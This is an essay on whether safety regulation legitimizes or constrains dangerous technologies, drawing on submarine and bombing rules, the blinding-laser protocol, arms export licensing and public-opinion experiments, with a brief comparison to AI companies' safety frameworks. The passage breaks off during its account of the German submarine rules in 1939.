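# When safety regulation legitimizes a dangerous technology and when it constrains it

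## What does it mean for a rule to legitimize a technology or to constrain it?

Laws on a dangerous technology broadly either regulate it, which means permitting it under conditions, or ban it, which means forbidding its use, its possession or both. Most of the historical record concerns weapons. Zagel, in *Researching the International Weapons Law*, counts the Declaration of St. Petersburg of 1868 as the first formal agreement to ban certain weapons in war, and states have been adding rules ever since.

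In November 1936 governments signed a short agreement in London on submarine warfare. It repeated word for word a rule from the *London Treaty on Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armaments, 1930* (lagen.nu, 1930). A submarine commander could sink a merchant ship only after bringing its passengers, crew and papers to a place of safety, unless the ship kept refusing to stop or resisted a search. Lifeboats counted as safe only near land or another ship, and in fair enough weather. The agreement drew 53 parties, according to the *Procès-verbal on Submarine Warfare of the Treaty of London, 1936* (lagen.nu, 1936). By contrast, the *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (United Nations, 1995), agreed in Vienna in October 1995, forbids armies to use lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, whatever procedure they follow, and forbids states to transfer them to anyone.

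Choosing between these models is harder than it seems for someone who wants less of a weapon, because the 1936 agreement applied to navies that already had submarines, while the 1995 protocol dealt with a weapon that was only then reaching the point of manufacture. The submarine rule also approved the use of submarines even as it limited it. A restatement of the rule in the casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) begins by calling their use "legitimate provided that" they treat merchant ships as surface vessels must.

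The same question has come up over artificial intelligence. A small number of companies build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Several of them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, publish safety frameworks, which are policies on which AI capabilities the company treats as dangerous (such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon) and what it will do when a model has them. A capability threshold is the level of ability meant to trigger stronger safeguards or a halt. The companies also compete, and racing means developing faster, or with less care, than one would without rivals. Critics suspect that the frameworks make racing respectable, while defenders think they are the first step to stopping it. A framework is closer in form to the submarine rule than to the laser protocol, since it permits development under conditions,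 with the large difference that the companies write the conditions themselves.

### Two senses of legitimacy

Philosophers and social scientists use "legitimacy" in two senses. The sociologist Max Weber used it descriptively, calling a system of authority legitimate when the people living under it believe in it, whether from tradition, faith in a leader or trust in its legality. In the normative sense, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces through Locke, Rousseau and Rawls, power is legitimate only if it meets some standard of justification. A regime can fail that standard even if everyone believes in it and obeys it.

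Kieran Tinkler, a legal officer in Britain's Royal Air Force, applies the distinction to war in the Lieber Institute's *Does International Humanitarian Law Confer Undue Legitimacy on Violence in War?* (2023). Empirical legitimacy means that people in fact accept the conduct, while normative legitimacy requires it to meet both legal and ethical standards. Tinkler describes a case that meets the legal standard but not the ethical one. Under international humanitarian law (the laws of war), a commander may strike a military target even if the commander mainly wants to kill nearby civilians, so long as the attackers take all feasible precautions and the expected civilian harm is not excessive for the military gain. Just war theorists agree in condemning that intention. The public may accept the strike because it is lawful, even though it is wrong.

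From here on, to legitimize a technology means to make it more widely accepted as proper, whether or not it deserves to be. With this empirical definition, people who disagree about whether a weapon is justified can still agree on whether a rule changed its reputation. To license is to legitimize by permission. The rule sets out what is allowed, and whoever follows it can claim approval. The political theorist David Beetham's account of legitimacy explains why rules are so useful for this. He holds that power is legitimate when people can justify it in terms of beliefs they already hold. Most people already believe that one should obey the law, so a government that can point to a law it has obeyed already has part of its justification.

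Stigma works against legitimacy. It is widespread disapproval of a technology itself and of those who own or use it. Campaigners can try to extend it from one weapon to another. In 1994, the ICRC put soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War on the cover of a brochure against laser weapons. Doswald-Beck (1996) gives an insider's account of this in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*.

A rule can also entrench a technology or displace effort, and these effects concern effort and money more than opinion. Entrenchment makes a technology harder to give up later because institutions, law and money have grown around it. This can happen without public approval, since armed forces can build their plans on a weapon that the public detests. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) summarizes work by the legal scholar Sean Watts, who found that weapons already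 integrated into military operations tend to resist regulation, as one would expect if entrenchment is real. Displacement occurs when effort shifts from what a rule forbids to a near substitute that it permits. After the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped battleships, the naval powers competed in heavy cruisers, whose numbers the treaty had not limited, so a count of battleships alone would overstate the treaty's success.

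### Where in a weapon's life a rule applies

Scharre and Lamberth arrange rules by the stage of a weapon's life at which they apply, from the technology behind it to its use in battle.

Restraint at the earliest stage denies access to a technology. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, for example, aims to keep the technology behind nuclear weapons from spreading to more states. A ban on production accepts that states could make a weapon but forbids them to develop, produce or stockpile it, as the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions do. Limits on numbers allow production up to a ceiling, as the Washington treaty did for battleships. Rules on use, such as the submarine rule, apply at the last stage and govern what armed forces may do with weapons they already have. Any of these restraints can rest on a treaty, but some rest on custom, a non-binding declaration or a tacit understanding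 between enemies.

A rule that applies at a late stage, such as use, leaves more of a technology in place than one that applies at development. A navy that obeys a rule on use keeps its shipyards, training schools and budget, which is why suspicion of licensing a technology falls mostly on such rules. Calling a rule a "ban" can obscure how much it leaves in place. The laser protocol forbids use and transfer, but its opening article does not forbid a state to build such a laser for itself and store it.

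### What would count as evidence

A rule constrains a technology when it makes actors build, hold, sell or use less of it, or do so more slowly, than they would have without the rule. Scharre and Lamberth look for restraint in development, quantity produced, deployment and use. They treat success as a matter of degree, since even the bans on chemical and biological weapons have had violators.

Use is the most direct sign of whether a rule constrains a weapon. If soldiers have a weapon and a reason to fire it but do not, something is holding them back. Stocks and production are easier to measure, at least where inspectors can get in. Investment takes longer to show a change, but it is harder to fake, because a government that expects to use a weapon again will usually keep paying for its successor. States outside the treaty have made no promise to stop, so when they stop too, disapproval may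 have spread beyond the signatories, or the weapon may not have been worth having.

Even when armies clearly show restraint, the rule may not be the reason. Scharre and Lamberth hold that fear of enemy reprisal, not international condemnation, restrains armies in the heat of war. If they are right, when two armies have the same weapon and neither uses it, deterrence is what holds them back, and the treaty may have done little more than define what was prohibited.

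The most visible sign that a rule legitimizes a technology is that officials cite the rule as a defense. During the Kosovo campaign of 1999, NATO presented its bombing as the most scrupulously lawful in modern history, and four years later the US military described the invasion of Iraq in similar terms. Such statements show that governments expect legal arguments to persuade the public, but not that the arguments succeed. Tinkler, in the Lieber Institute article, goes too far in concluding from them that the law is decisive in making the public accept what armies do, and concedes that there is very little data on how far compliance with the law shapes opinion.

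Another sign is a budget that grows under a rule, especially if the people asking for the money cite the rule. A third is reform that fails because a rule already exists. When the ICRC first sought a treaty on blinding lasers, it met what Doswald-Beck calls a general unwillingness, as a matter of principle, to add to existing humanitarian treaties. But the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, in a list of eight factors that affect whether a weapons ban succeeds, says an existing treaty or regulation may help later arms control, unless the weapon has since become more useful. An early rule seems able to help or hinder later ones, and one has to look at what happened next to find out which it did.

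A single rule can also constrain a technology and legitimize it at the same time. In September 1995 the US Department of Defense announced that it prohibited lasers designed to blind and would support a treaty against them. In the same statement it described other laser systems as legitimate and "absolutely vital to our modern military." Distinguishing blinding lasers from other lasers helped the Pentagon both give up the blinding ones and defend the rest.

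When a rule both legitimizes a technology and constrains it, the net result depends on the size of each effect. For example, a hypothetical rule might make each use of a weapon 30 percent less harmful, but also make the weapon respectable enough that armies use it 50 percent more often. Total harm would then be 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05 times what it was before, a slight increase even though every soldier obeyed the rule. If use rose by only 20 percent, total harm would fall to 0.84 times its earlier level. Neither legitimization nor perfect compliance is therefore enough to show whether a rule reduced harm overall.

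### The missing comparison case

All of these signs share a difficulty. "Less than they would have without the rule" refers to a world that nobody can observe.

States mostly keep the treaties they sign. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, explained why this is weaker evidence of cooperation than it sounds. They imagine a school board member who decides that rehearsals are useless because orchestras in a district that cut them play no more wrong notes at concerts, when in fact those orchestras had switched to easier pieces. States also choose their treaties, and few will spend years negotiating one they expect to break. A treaty should therefore be judged by its depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper treaties are harder to enforce. In the paper's worked example, two states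 start with tariffs of 100 percent. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent holds if each side answers cheating with two periods of retaliation, but a cut of more than about 37 percent doesn't hold even if the retaliation lasts forever.

Treaties may also attract states that would have complied anyway, without changing what they do. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) compares this problem to a drug trial in which people choose whether to take the drug, so its effect can't be separated from the condition of those who wanted it. The paper examines a provision of the International Monetary Fund's treaty under which states promise not to restrict payments for current international transactions. The political scientist Beth Simmons had estimated that signing made a state up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions. But von Stein found that the share of future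 signatories with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent before they signed, starting about four years ahead. After a statistical correction for the unobserved reasons that lead states to sign, the treaty itself seemed to have little effect.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen states and constrain them. A government that means to comply is more likely to sign, and once it has signed, it has a reputation to lose if it later reneges. Changes it makes to comply before signing may also be an effect of the treaty. They also found that, with the other modeling choices held fixed, correcting for selection lowered the estimated effect only from about 16 points to 13. When they compared signatories with similar non-signatories, the effect was close to the original estimate. Their theoretical argument seems right,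 and it matters for weapons because a treaty can still constrain states after signing even if the willing ones signed first.

Researchers in that dispute had data from up to 133 countries and three decades. Weapons programs are fewer, and governments hide them. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that of 13 statistical studies of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, six linked membership to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no link. The most careful of them, by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, matched members with non-members that had looked about equally likely to join. It put the yearly chance of pursuing nuclear weapons at 1.14 percent for members and 6.65 percent for the others. Only a large hidden bias could reverse a gap that big. But a government that secretly wants the bomb has every reason to look like one that doesn't,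 and no matching method can detect the difference. For most weapons there are too few cases to match, so the better evidence comes from what a state was about to do when the rule was introduced. If a state cancels a weapon already on order, that is stronger evidence that the rule constrained it than if it renounces a weapon nobody wanted.

Claims that a rule legitimizes something need a comparison case as much as claims that it constrains something. NATO would presumably have defended the Kosovo campaign somehow even if no laws of war had existed. To show that the law made the bombing more acceptable, one would have to know how the public would have received a defense that didn't cite the law.

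A selection effect can also distort comparisons of bans with regulations. States may ban only weapons of little military use, in which case a ban's success is weak evidence that bans work. This suspicion has good support. Watts and Crootof separately treat a weapon's effectiveness as arguably the most important influence on whether states will accept control of it, and Scharre and Lamberth write that most successful bans are against weapons that are not particularly effective. If states ban weapons they can spare and only regulate those they need, bans will look effective and regulations permissive, even if the form of the rule makes no difference. Scharre and Lamberth nevertheless call it oversimplified to conclude that no weapon with military value can be banned. Only a comparison across cases can test whether the form of a rule matters once military value is held constant.

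## Do the laws of war make violence more acceptable?

States that ban only the weapons they can spare may also write the rest of the laws of war to suit their military needs. Two human rights lawyers, Chris af Jochnick and Roger Normand, made that charge in two articles in the *Harvard International Law Journal*. In *The Legitimation of Violence*, Jochnick and Normand (1994) argue that the laws of war have made wartime violence easier, and that governments wrote them to put military necessity ahead of humanitarian values. Tinkler rejects part of their critique but calls it the most influential of its kind.

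### Rules that cost armies little

On one account, the laws of war make violence more acceptable because governments write them and have refused any limit on fighting beyond what a competent general would observe anyway. Armies agreed not to attack civilians because such attacks seldom win wars. Where governments could not avoid a subject, they chose wording vague enough to fit almost any maneuver. The public takes a legal war to be just and fairly humane, though strictly it is only one that complies with a set of technical rules. A government that obeys rules that barely restrict it therefore gets credit for restraint, and people extend that credit to everything the rules permit.

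The claim about what the rules contain is the familiar complaint that shallow treaties require little of states beyond what they were already doing. The claim about the public goes further, because a shallow treaty that would otherwise be merely useless does harm if people believe it requires real change.

The historical evidence begins with the St. Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned small exploding projectiles. Jochnick and Normand call the weapon unreliable and already obsolete, but the case is less clear than that, because Russia proposed the ban after its own army had developed such a bullet. The Hague peace conferences of 1899 and 1907 support their argument better. Delegates spoke of humanity, but military concerns determined the text, and the rules on bombardment were so loose that they led to what Jochnick and Normand call the "'lawful' slaughter of civilians." After the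 Second World War, the Nuremberg tribunal convicted no one of unlawful aerial bombing. In Jochnick and Normand's account, the modern position that an army may do almost anything that serves a clear military objective comes from Nuremberg.

Von Bernstorff and Mensching (2023), in *The dark legacy of Nuremberg*, agree that the trials legitimated the bombing after the fact, but they blame the tribunal's refusal to enforce the law, which they say was restrictive before the war and decayed as a result. If they are right, the tribunal's silence made bombing acceptable, and a court willing to enforce the same rules could have condemned it.

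Sometimes, however, the law itself permitted the violence. The Lieber Code, the Union army's manual of 1863, allowed a besieging commander to drive expelled civilians back into a starving town to hasten its surrender. In 1948 American judges at Nuremberg followed that tradition when they cleared Field Marshal Wilhelm von Leeb over an order to fire on civilians trying to leave Leningrad. States have since prohibited starving civilians as a method of warfare, in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions.

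*The Dismal History of the Laws of War* (2011) cites the legal scholar Paul Kahn's remark that the twentieth century's new rules of war arrived almost exactly when warfare became more destructive than ever before. This timing is suggestive at best. Governments tend to write rules after terrible wars, so new rules would accompany destructive warfare even if they never contributed to the destruction.

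### The Gulf War of 1991

Jochnick and Normand used the war over Kuwait as their modern test case. The American-led coalition fought Iraq for 43 days and gained a reputation for waging one of the cleanest and most legal wars in history. Its leaders repeatedly cited international law to condemn Iraqi conduct and to praise their own restraint.

Much of the harm to Iraqi civilians came from attacks on the electricity supply. The US Department of Defense set out the legal case for these attacks in its *Report to Congress on the Conduct of the Persian Gulf War*, which the ICRC reprints in its casebook. Power grids can serve both soldiers and civilians, so lawyers call them dual-use. An army may attack dual-use objects if they contribute to the enemy's military effort and destroying them brings a definite advantage. Some Iraqi bases had no generators, and the factories that made chemical and biological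 weapons drew on the national grid. But a modern city also needs electricity to pump water and treat sewage. According to Crimes of War's *Gulf War*, the strikes left sewage plants in many civilian areas inoperable.

In *The Lawyers' War*, a chapter of a book on military lawyers, Craig Jones follows those who helped plan these attacks. Their legal interpretations made dual-use infrastructure a legitimate target. They also had to apply the rule of proportionality, which weighs expected civilian harm against military gain, and Jones finds that their calculations failed to account properly for harm that emerged slowly, long after the bombing.

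Jochnick and Normand report that most independent studies put the Gulf War's civilian death toll above 100,000, and they suggest that the law may have increased the destruction by covering the bombing with a "protective veil of justice." That number is hard to attribute to the bombing alone, because sanctions and the crushing of two uprisings also killed Iraqis that year. The claim that the law increased the destruction also depends on whether the coalition would have spared the power stations if no law had allowed it to hit them. That seems doubtful, since American aircraft knocked out most of North Korea's power supply in 1952 with far less legal advice. The Gulf War is better evidence about reputation, because it shows that a coalition can follow a defensible reading of the rules, wreck a country's sanitation and still be seen as humane.

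### Humane war and long war

Jochnick and Normand did not want to abolish the laws of war. They expected wars to continue for the foreseeable future, thought even minor limits were worth having, and saw those limits as steps toward ending war altogether. Piperides (2025), in *How International Legal Humanitarianism Legitimises War and the Deprivation of Human Life*, rejects this gradual approach. The two men who shared the first Nobel Peace Prize had a similar disagreement. Henry Dunant, the founder of the ICRC, thought war was unavoidable and wanted to humanize it, while the French pacifist Frédéric Passy wanted to prevent it. Piperides sides with Passy and argues that anti-war movements should oppose war itself, because legal reforms that keep war humane end up legitimizing it.

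Piperides also thinks that Jochnick and Normand expect too much of better drafting. The thesis draws on the legal scholar David Kennedy, who describes the laws of war as a vocabulary that officers and humanitarians share. Humanitarians look to it to limit violence, and soldiers for assurance that their killing is authorized. If the law works like that, tighter wording will not settle much, because in combat the commander has the final say on what the words mean.

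The Yale historian and law professor Samuel Moyn argues in *Humane* (2021) that a less brutal war is easier to prolong. Atrocities and heavy casualties turn a public against a war, so a government that reduces them also reduces the pressure to stop. Moyn's main example is the American war on terror. President Obama replaced large ground forces with armed drones and, as The New Republic recounts, presented narrow targeting as the course "least likely to result in the loss of innocent life." A rule that reduces the harm of each use can increase total harm by encouraging more use, and a rule that reduces a war's yearly deaths can do the same by prolonging the war. For example, a war that kills half as many people a year but lasts three times as long kills 50 percent more people in total.

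Moyn's mechanism is plausible, but the law's part is hard to separate from the technology's. A drone keeps its pilot out of danger, and a government that loses no soldiers can fight for longer whether or not its lawyers approve each strike. Brutal wars can also be long, as when the Soviet army fought in Afghanistan for nine years with little concern for humane conduct.

### Did the rules ever go beyond military practice?

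In an article for the Lieber Institute, Tinkler, a Royal Air Force lawyer, concedes to critics that military needs have usually come before humanitarian ones in shaping the law. Even the Martens clause of 1899, which humanitarians celebrate because it invokes the laws of humanity in cases no treaty covers, was introduced to end a dispute between great powers and smaller nations. Tinkler also accepts that legality makes the public more willing to tolerate violence, but denies that law alone can make conduct right.

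The disagreement is over whether the rules ever require more than good military practice. Tinkler's counterexample is Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I, which bans indiscriminate attacks. An attack is indiscriminate if the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective, uses a weapon or method that cannot be directed at one, or cannot limit its effects as the protocol requires. According to Tinkler, the ban went far beyond traditional practice in 1977 and has since become customary law that binds states whether or not they joined the protocol, in both civil and international wars.

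One burdensome rule is enough to refute the claim that states never accept any. It is weaker evidence of how armies behave, because customary status shows that states accept a duty, and Tinkler does not compare bombing before and after the rule. Von Bernstorff and Mensching see the same protocol as the downfall of the principle of distinction, the duty to tell civilians from soldiers. They compare it with what the law required before 1939, whereas Tinkler compares it with what armed forces were doing. Tinkler's baseline is better for judging constraint, because air forces had abandoned the older law by the middle of the Second World War.

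Tinkler also argues that the more humanitarians insist that the laws of war exist to protect people, the more they help the public accept conduct that humanitarians themselves find deficient. If Tinkler is right, humanitarians would do better to describe the law as a compromise. That would also help persuade generals, since the best argument for respecting the law is that armed forces can obey it and still win.

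### Export licenses as a defense

Arms exports allow a closer look at legitimization because a government must decide on each license and may have to defend the decision in public. The UN General Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty in April 2013 by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. Stavrianakis (2018) explains in *Controlling weapons circulation in a postcolonial militarised world* that the treaty requires a state to refuse a transfer that would break a UN arms embargo or help to commit genocide or war crimes. For any other sale, the state must assess the risks, including those to human rights and the laws of war, and then decide for itself. The treaty does not cover weapons a state buys at home for its own forces.

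Supporters expected the Arms Trade Treaty to reduce human suffering, but *Legitimizing liberal militarism* (Stavrianakis, 2016) argues that one of its main effects was to legitimize the exports and wars of liberal democracies. During the negotiations, the American and British governments described their own exports as moral and responsible, and both could add that their national licensing rules exceeded the treaty's standards. A treaty whose standards are lower than a government's existing rules will not change that government's sales, but it lets the government say publicly that it exceeds an international standard.

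Egypt is one of Stavrianakis's cases. After the military takeover of 2013, the United States delayed deliveries of F-16 fighters but kept providing spare parts and training. France, a party to the treaty, and Russia, which never signed it, reportedly made large sales to Egypt. Sales shifted from one seller to others, which left Egypt well armed.

However, the arms trade already had considerable legitimacy before the treaty, though the treaty may have added to it. Stavrianakis notes that authorities were licensing weapons exports as early as the sixteenth century, and that campaigners could not treat the whole trade as they had treated landmines because its legitimacy was deeply entrenched.

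Britain's arms sales to Saudi Arabia are the hardest case for either side. A Saudi-led coalition began bombing Yemen in 2015, partly with British aircraft and bombs, and ministers answered critics by saying the licensing system was rigorous. Under Britain's own criteria, ministers must refuse a license if there is a clear risk that the buyer might use the goods in a serious violation of the laws of war. Campaign Against Arms Trade, a British pressure group, took the government to court over that rule.

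The High Court sided with ministers in 2017. In June 2019 the Court of Appeal overturned that ruling and found the licensing process irrational because officials had not tried to decide whether past Saudi strikes had broken the law. The government stopped granting new licenses for weapons that the coalition might use in Yemen, though existing licenses stayed in force. It resumed granting them in July 2020 after concluding that any violations were isolated incidents. The High Court rejected a second challenge in 2023.

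The rule that ministers cited as proof of their care also gave their opponents grounds to sue, and it held up new sales for about a year. The interruption was small, and the government ended it by doing the missing assessment and reaching a conclusion that suited it. Still, without a written criterion, the campaigners would have had nothing to enforce. The Arms Trade Treaty itself contributed little to either effect, since Britain's criteria are older than the treaty and set a lower bar for refusal than its "overriding risk."

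### What the public makes of legality

Survey experiments come closest to testing whether a legal defense persuades anyone. Researchers give randomly chosen groups different versions of the same story, so any systematic difference in the answers comes from the wording. The legitimacy argument holds only if people become more supportive of an act when they hear that it is lawful, but most of the experiments have tested whether people become less supportive when they hear that it is illegal.

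*International law, military effectiveness, and public support for drone strikes* (Kreps and Wallace, 2016) is one of the best-known studies of this question. In September 2013, Kreps and Wallace surveyed about 2,000 American adults on drone strikes against suspected terrorists. Some respondents read an argument from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the United Nations or a human rights group such as Human Rights Watch about military effectiveness, the sovereignty of the countries where strikes took place or the protection of civilians. A baseline group read no argument. According to the scholars' summary on OpenGlobalRights, *International law and US public support for drone strikes*, approval fell by 6 to 8 percentage points when the UN or the human rights group said that strikes violated sovereignty or did too little to protect civilians. Criticism of the strikes' effectiveness had about half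 that effect, and the government's claims changed opinion very little.

The weak effect of the government's claims is slight evidence against the idea that officials can win public support for a weapon by calling it lawful. To match the real debate, the experiment had the government always defend drones and the other speakers always attack them, so the result could mean that claims of legality don't persuade, or that people discount praise from an interested party. It could also mean that most Americans who were open to the argument already approved of drones, since polls at the time showed consistent support. A critic wrote for OpenGlobalRights that the study left out the risk to a country's own troops, which may matter more to the public than either law or effectiveness.

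Other studies found effects in the same direction. Kreps had earlier varied whether strikes complied with the laws of war and whether they had legal authorization, and Good Authority reports that every treatment lowered support. Dill, in *Law and Survival in Israel and Palestine*, reports that the label "illegal" lowers support by 9 percent for bombing civilians and 6 percent for drone strikes, though researchers in Israel have found a very slight rise. Dill also describes evidence that Americans prefer strikes that conform to the law even when nobody mentions the law to them. That preference is fragile, since people will accept many foreign civilian deaths to win or to protect their own soldiers. Chilton, in *The Laws of War and Public Opinion*, found only qualified support for the idea that public opinion pushes democracies to comply, and tied it to the expectation that the enemy would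 comply too.

Experiments on nuclear weapons mostly test the effect of stigma, and that of law only secondarily. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked a national sample of Americans to choose between a nuclear and a conventional strike on an al-Qaeda weapons laboratory. About a fifth preferred the nuclear strike when the two were equally likely to succeed, and about half did when it was twice as likely to succeed. Stigma looks weak by that measure, but it looks stronger in a newer experiment by David Allison, Stephen Herzog and Lauren Sukin. *What makes a weapon too horrific to use?*, from the Peace Research Center Prague, reports that Americans in this experiment cared about the type of weapon even when casualties and effectiveness were the same. They liked cyberattacks best, then conventional strikes, and they preferred cluster munitions to chemical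 and biological weapons. Treaties ban all three of those weapons, so a ban alone can't explain the order.

Governments can also use arguments about law to weaken a rule. In *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, Herzog, Baron and Gibbons (2022) showed 1,219 Americans the US government's criticisms of the treaty that prohibits nuclear weapons, along with cues about what other groups thought. Official criticism increased opposition to the treaty most, especially when it concerned security or the treaty's institutional design. None of the messages greatly changed people's existing dislike of nuclear arms. Daarstad, Park and Balogh reproduced the main finding from the original data. Official messages had barely changed views on drones, and they may have had more effect here because few Americans had a settled opinion about an unfamiliar treaty.

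The best evidence on whether people support violence more when told it is lawful comes from the Netherlands. In *What Drives Support for Armed Humanitarian Intervention?*, Mazepus, Aloyo and Kubalová (2024) gave 1,606 Dutch citizens a story about a military intervention to stop mass atrocities. Some versions called the intervention legal because the UN Security Council had approved it, some called it illegal because the council had not, and some didn't mention law. The stated chance of success also varied. Average support was 4.95 when the intervention was called legal, 4.64 when law wasn't mentioned and 4.51 when it was called illegal. Compared with not mentioning law, calling the intervention legal raised support by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a small but statistically significant effect. Calling it illegal lowered support by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, which was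 not statistically significant.

The legitimacy argument predicts this pattern, which is roughly the reverse of the drone results. Mazepus and colleagues suggest that respondents may have assumed the intervention was illegal unless they read that it was legal. Americans, by contrast, may have assumed that their own government's drone strikes were legal. If so, a legal label changes people's views only when it contradicts what they already assumed, and calling a weapon lawful would increase support most where the public suspects it is unlawful.

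The Dutch experiment concerned the decision to go to war, not a weapon, and it tied legality to the Security Council's approval. Chu (2025) argues that international institutions legitimize wars mainly by showing people that countries like their own approve, and presents evidence against the explanation that legality makes wars seem legitimate. If Chu is right, the Dutch respondents may have been reacting to the approval of similar countries rather than to the war's legality.

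Surveys can also shift the attitudes they measure. An earlier experiment seemed to show that Americans would accept a nuclear attack on an Iranian city that killed up to two million civilians. UMass Amherst reported that Charli Carpenter and Alex Montgomery found that result highly misleading and concluded that Americans care deeply about protecting civilians. *Breaking Bad* presents evidence that just asking people for their preferences about war crimes worsens their understanding of what the law requires, and that telling them about earlier findings can inflate support for such crimes.

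Two studies come closer to testing rules on how a government uses a weapon. *The Moral Legitimacy of Drone Strikes* (2022) reports an experiment that varied how a country used drones and whether it limited strikes alone or together with other states. Hanchett (2022), in *International approval shapes public perceptions of drone warfare*, describes a Cornell team's survey based on a similar contrast between France, which submits its strikes to the UN for approval, and the United States, which typically does not. Respondents were more likely to support strikes with international approval and to see them as legitimate. Both studies compare limits that a government sets for itself with limits that involve others. To show that a government's own rules make its strikes more acceptable, an experiment would have to compare strikes under those rules with strikes under no rules.

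## What happened when states tried to regulate submarines and bombing?

The history of submarines and bombers can show how rules hold up in war, which opinion surveys can't. Governments spent the decades before 1939 trying to abolish or restrict both weapons, then used them in a world war.

### Britain tries to abolish the submarine

The case for abolishing submarines came from the First World War. *The Submarine* (1937), an article in New Zealand's Evening Post, put the toll of unrestricted naval warfare at more than 11 million tons of shipping and 16,000 non-combatants.

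At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921 and 1922, Britain proposed to abolish submarines. Lord Lee, who argued the British case, complained that the American plan for limiting navies would let them add submarines. According to a report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, the United States then had 83,500 tons of submarines, Britain 80,500, Japan 32,200, France 28,360 and Italy 18,200. The plan would have let the United States add 6,500 tons and Britain 9,500. *Submarines in Warfare*, also in Papers Past, records that the French, Italian and Japanese delegates opposed abolition while condemning the way Germany had used its submarines. On December 28, 1921, France demanded the right to build up to 90,000 tons, more than three times what it had. Arthur Balfour replied that Britain would then insist on its own freedom to build, and the conference ended without any limit on submarine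 numbers.

These positions followed each country's interests fairly closely. Britain lived on imported food and had a powerful surface fleet, so it had the most to lose from submarines and the least need of them. The Italian delegate Dino Grandi later replied that abolition would favor the stronger navies, as The Spectator reported in 1930. American policy was less steady. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Submarines and Disarmament Conferences* notes that the American delegation's own advisory committee opposed abolition in Washington, but by 1930 the United States supported it.

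The Washington conference agreed on a treaty about how navies could use submarines that was much stricter than the rule that eventually took effect. In the U.S. State Department's text, *Unperfected Treaty No. R–6* (1922), the five powers recognized "the practical impossibility of using submarines as commerce destroyers" without breaking the rules that protected civilians at sea. They therefore banned submarine attacks on merchant shipping. Anyone who broke the rules on merchant ships could be tried as if for piracy, even if they were following a superior's orders. The treaty never took effect because all five powers had to ratify it and France did not.

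Britain tried again at the London Naval Conference of 1930, this time with American support, and France and Japan again refused. The Comms Museum lists 99 French submarines built, under construction or planned, against 66 for the British Empire and 127 for the United States. The conference instead adopted the rule that a submarine must put passengers and crew in a place of safety before sinking a merchant ship. It dropped the 1922 admission that submarines could not comply, the ban that followed from it and the criminal penalty. A defense lawyer at Nuremberg emphasized the missing penalty in July 1946, in a speech that Harvard Law School has published. The conference also capped the American, British and Japanese submarine fleets at 52,700 tons each. This was a real constraint, well below what Britain and the United States had owned in 1921, but it expired at the end of 1936, while the rule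 on merchant ships remained in force.

This rule arguably legitimized the submarine. Governments that wanted to keep submarines offered it as the alternative to abolition. France told the conference that it could not accept abolition but was ready to agree to regulation, and Japan offered to outlaw "the illegitimate use of a legitimate agency of war." During the Second World War, the American lawyer George Grafton Wilson wrote in *The Submarine and Place of Safety* that the submarine was now "unquestionably admitted to be a legitimate instrument of naval warfare," provided that it conformed to reasonable regulations. The rule made France's refusal to give up submarines more respectable, but it probably did not change how many there were, since France had 47 under construction and was unlikely to scrap them even without a rule.

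### A rule the weapon could not obey

A submarine is valuable because it can hide. To follow the London rule, its commander had to surface, order the merchant ship to stop, examine its papers and find somewhere safe for everyone on board. A surfaced submarine was so fragile that a merchant ship could sink it by ramming or with a single gun. The submarine had no room for another ship's crew, and lifeboats in the open ocean rarely counted as safe.

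Early in the First World War, Scharre and Lamberth recount, German submarines fired warning shots, searched ships and saw to the crews' safety before sinking them. But Britain had begun arming merchant ships in 1913. It assured the United States that these ships would never fire first, while telling their captains that they could treat any approaching submarine as hostile. In January 1916 the American government conceded that guns on a merchant ship looked like offensive weapons, since their purpose was to stop submarines from warning and searching the ship. A year later Germany stopped giving warnings entirely.

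Everyone who met in London in 1930 had seen the submarine rule fail once. In practice, it forbade what submarines did best, whereas critics of the laws of war usually complain that they forbid only what armed forces can do without. A navy could obey the rule reliably only by leaving merchant ships alone, which the 1922 treaty had required outright. Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, observes that some weapons rules win agreement at first and then prove wholly inadequate in wartime.

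Agreement was easy to get because joining placed no burden on a state until there was a war. The powers reaffirmed the rule on November 6, 1936, and the UK Government's *Procès-Verbal relating to the Rules of Submarine Warfare* shows that Germany joined seventeen days later, before any other outside state.

### How the submarine rule collapsed

On September 3, 1939, the day Britain declared war, Hitler ordered German submarines to follow the rule. *The Trial of Admiral Doenitz*, the Navy Department Library's condensed version of a 1946 report by three American naval officers, dates the events that followed. Almost at once a submarine sank the liner *Athenia* against orders, and the Germans altered the submarine's log to hide the sinking. By September 24, captains could immediately attack any ship that used its radio when ordered to stop. That same day, Britain announced that it would soon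 arm all its merchant ships. Germany permitted attacks on escorted passenger ships on October 29 and on armed liners on November 17. The rule ended on November 24, less than twelve weeks after Hitler's order, when Germany warned neutral ships that they entered the waters around Britain at their own risk.

The rule may still have influenced Germany. The German navy loosened its orders step by step, and it lied about some of them. In shallow water, captains could torpedo neutral ships only if the torpedo's wake would not be visible, and they then had to fake their logs so that Germany could blame mines. A government wholly indifferent to the rule would not have taken these precautions. But Karl Dönitz, who commanded the submarines, explained the caution by recalling the power of English propaganda in the previous war, which sounds more like fear of neutral opinion than respect for a treaty.

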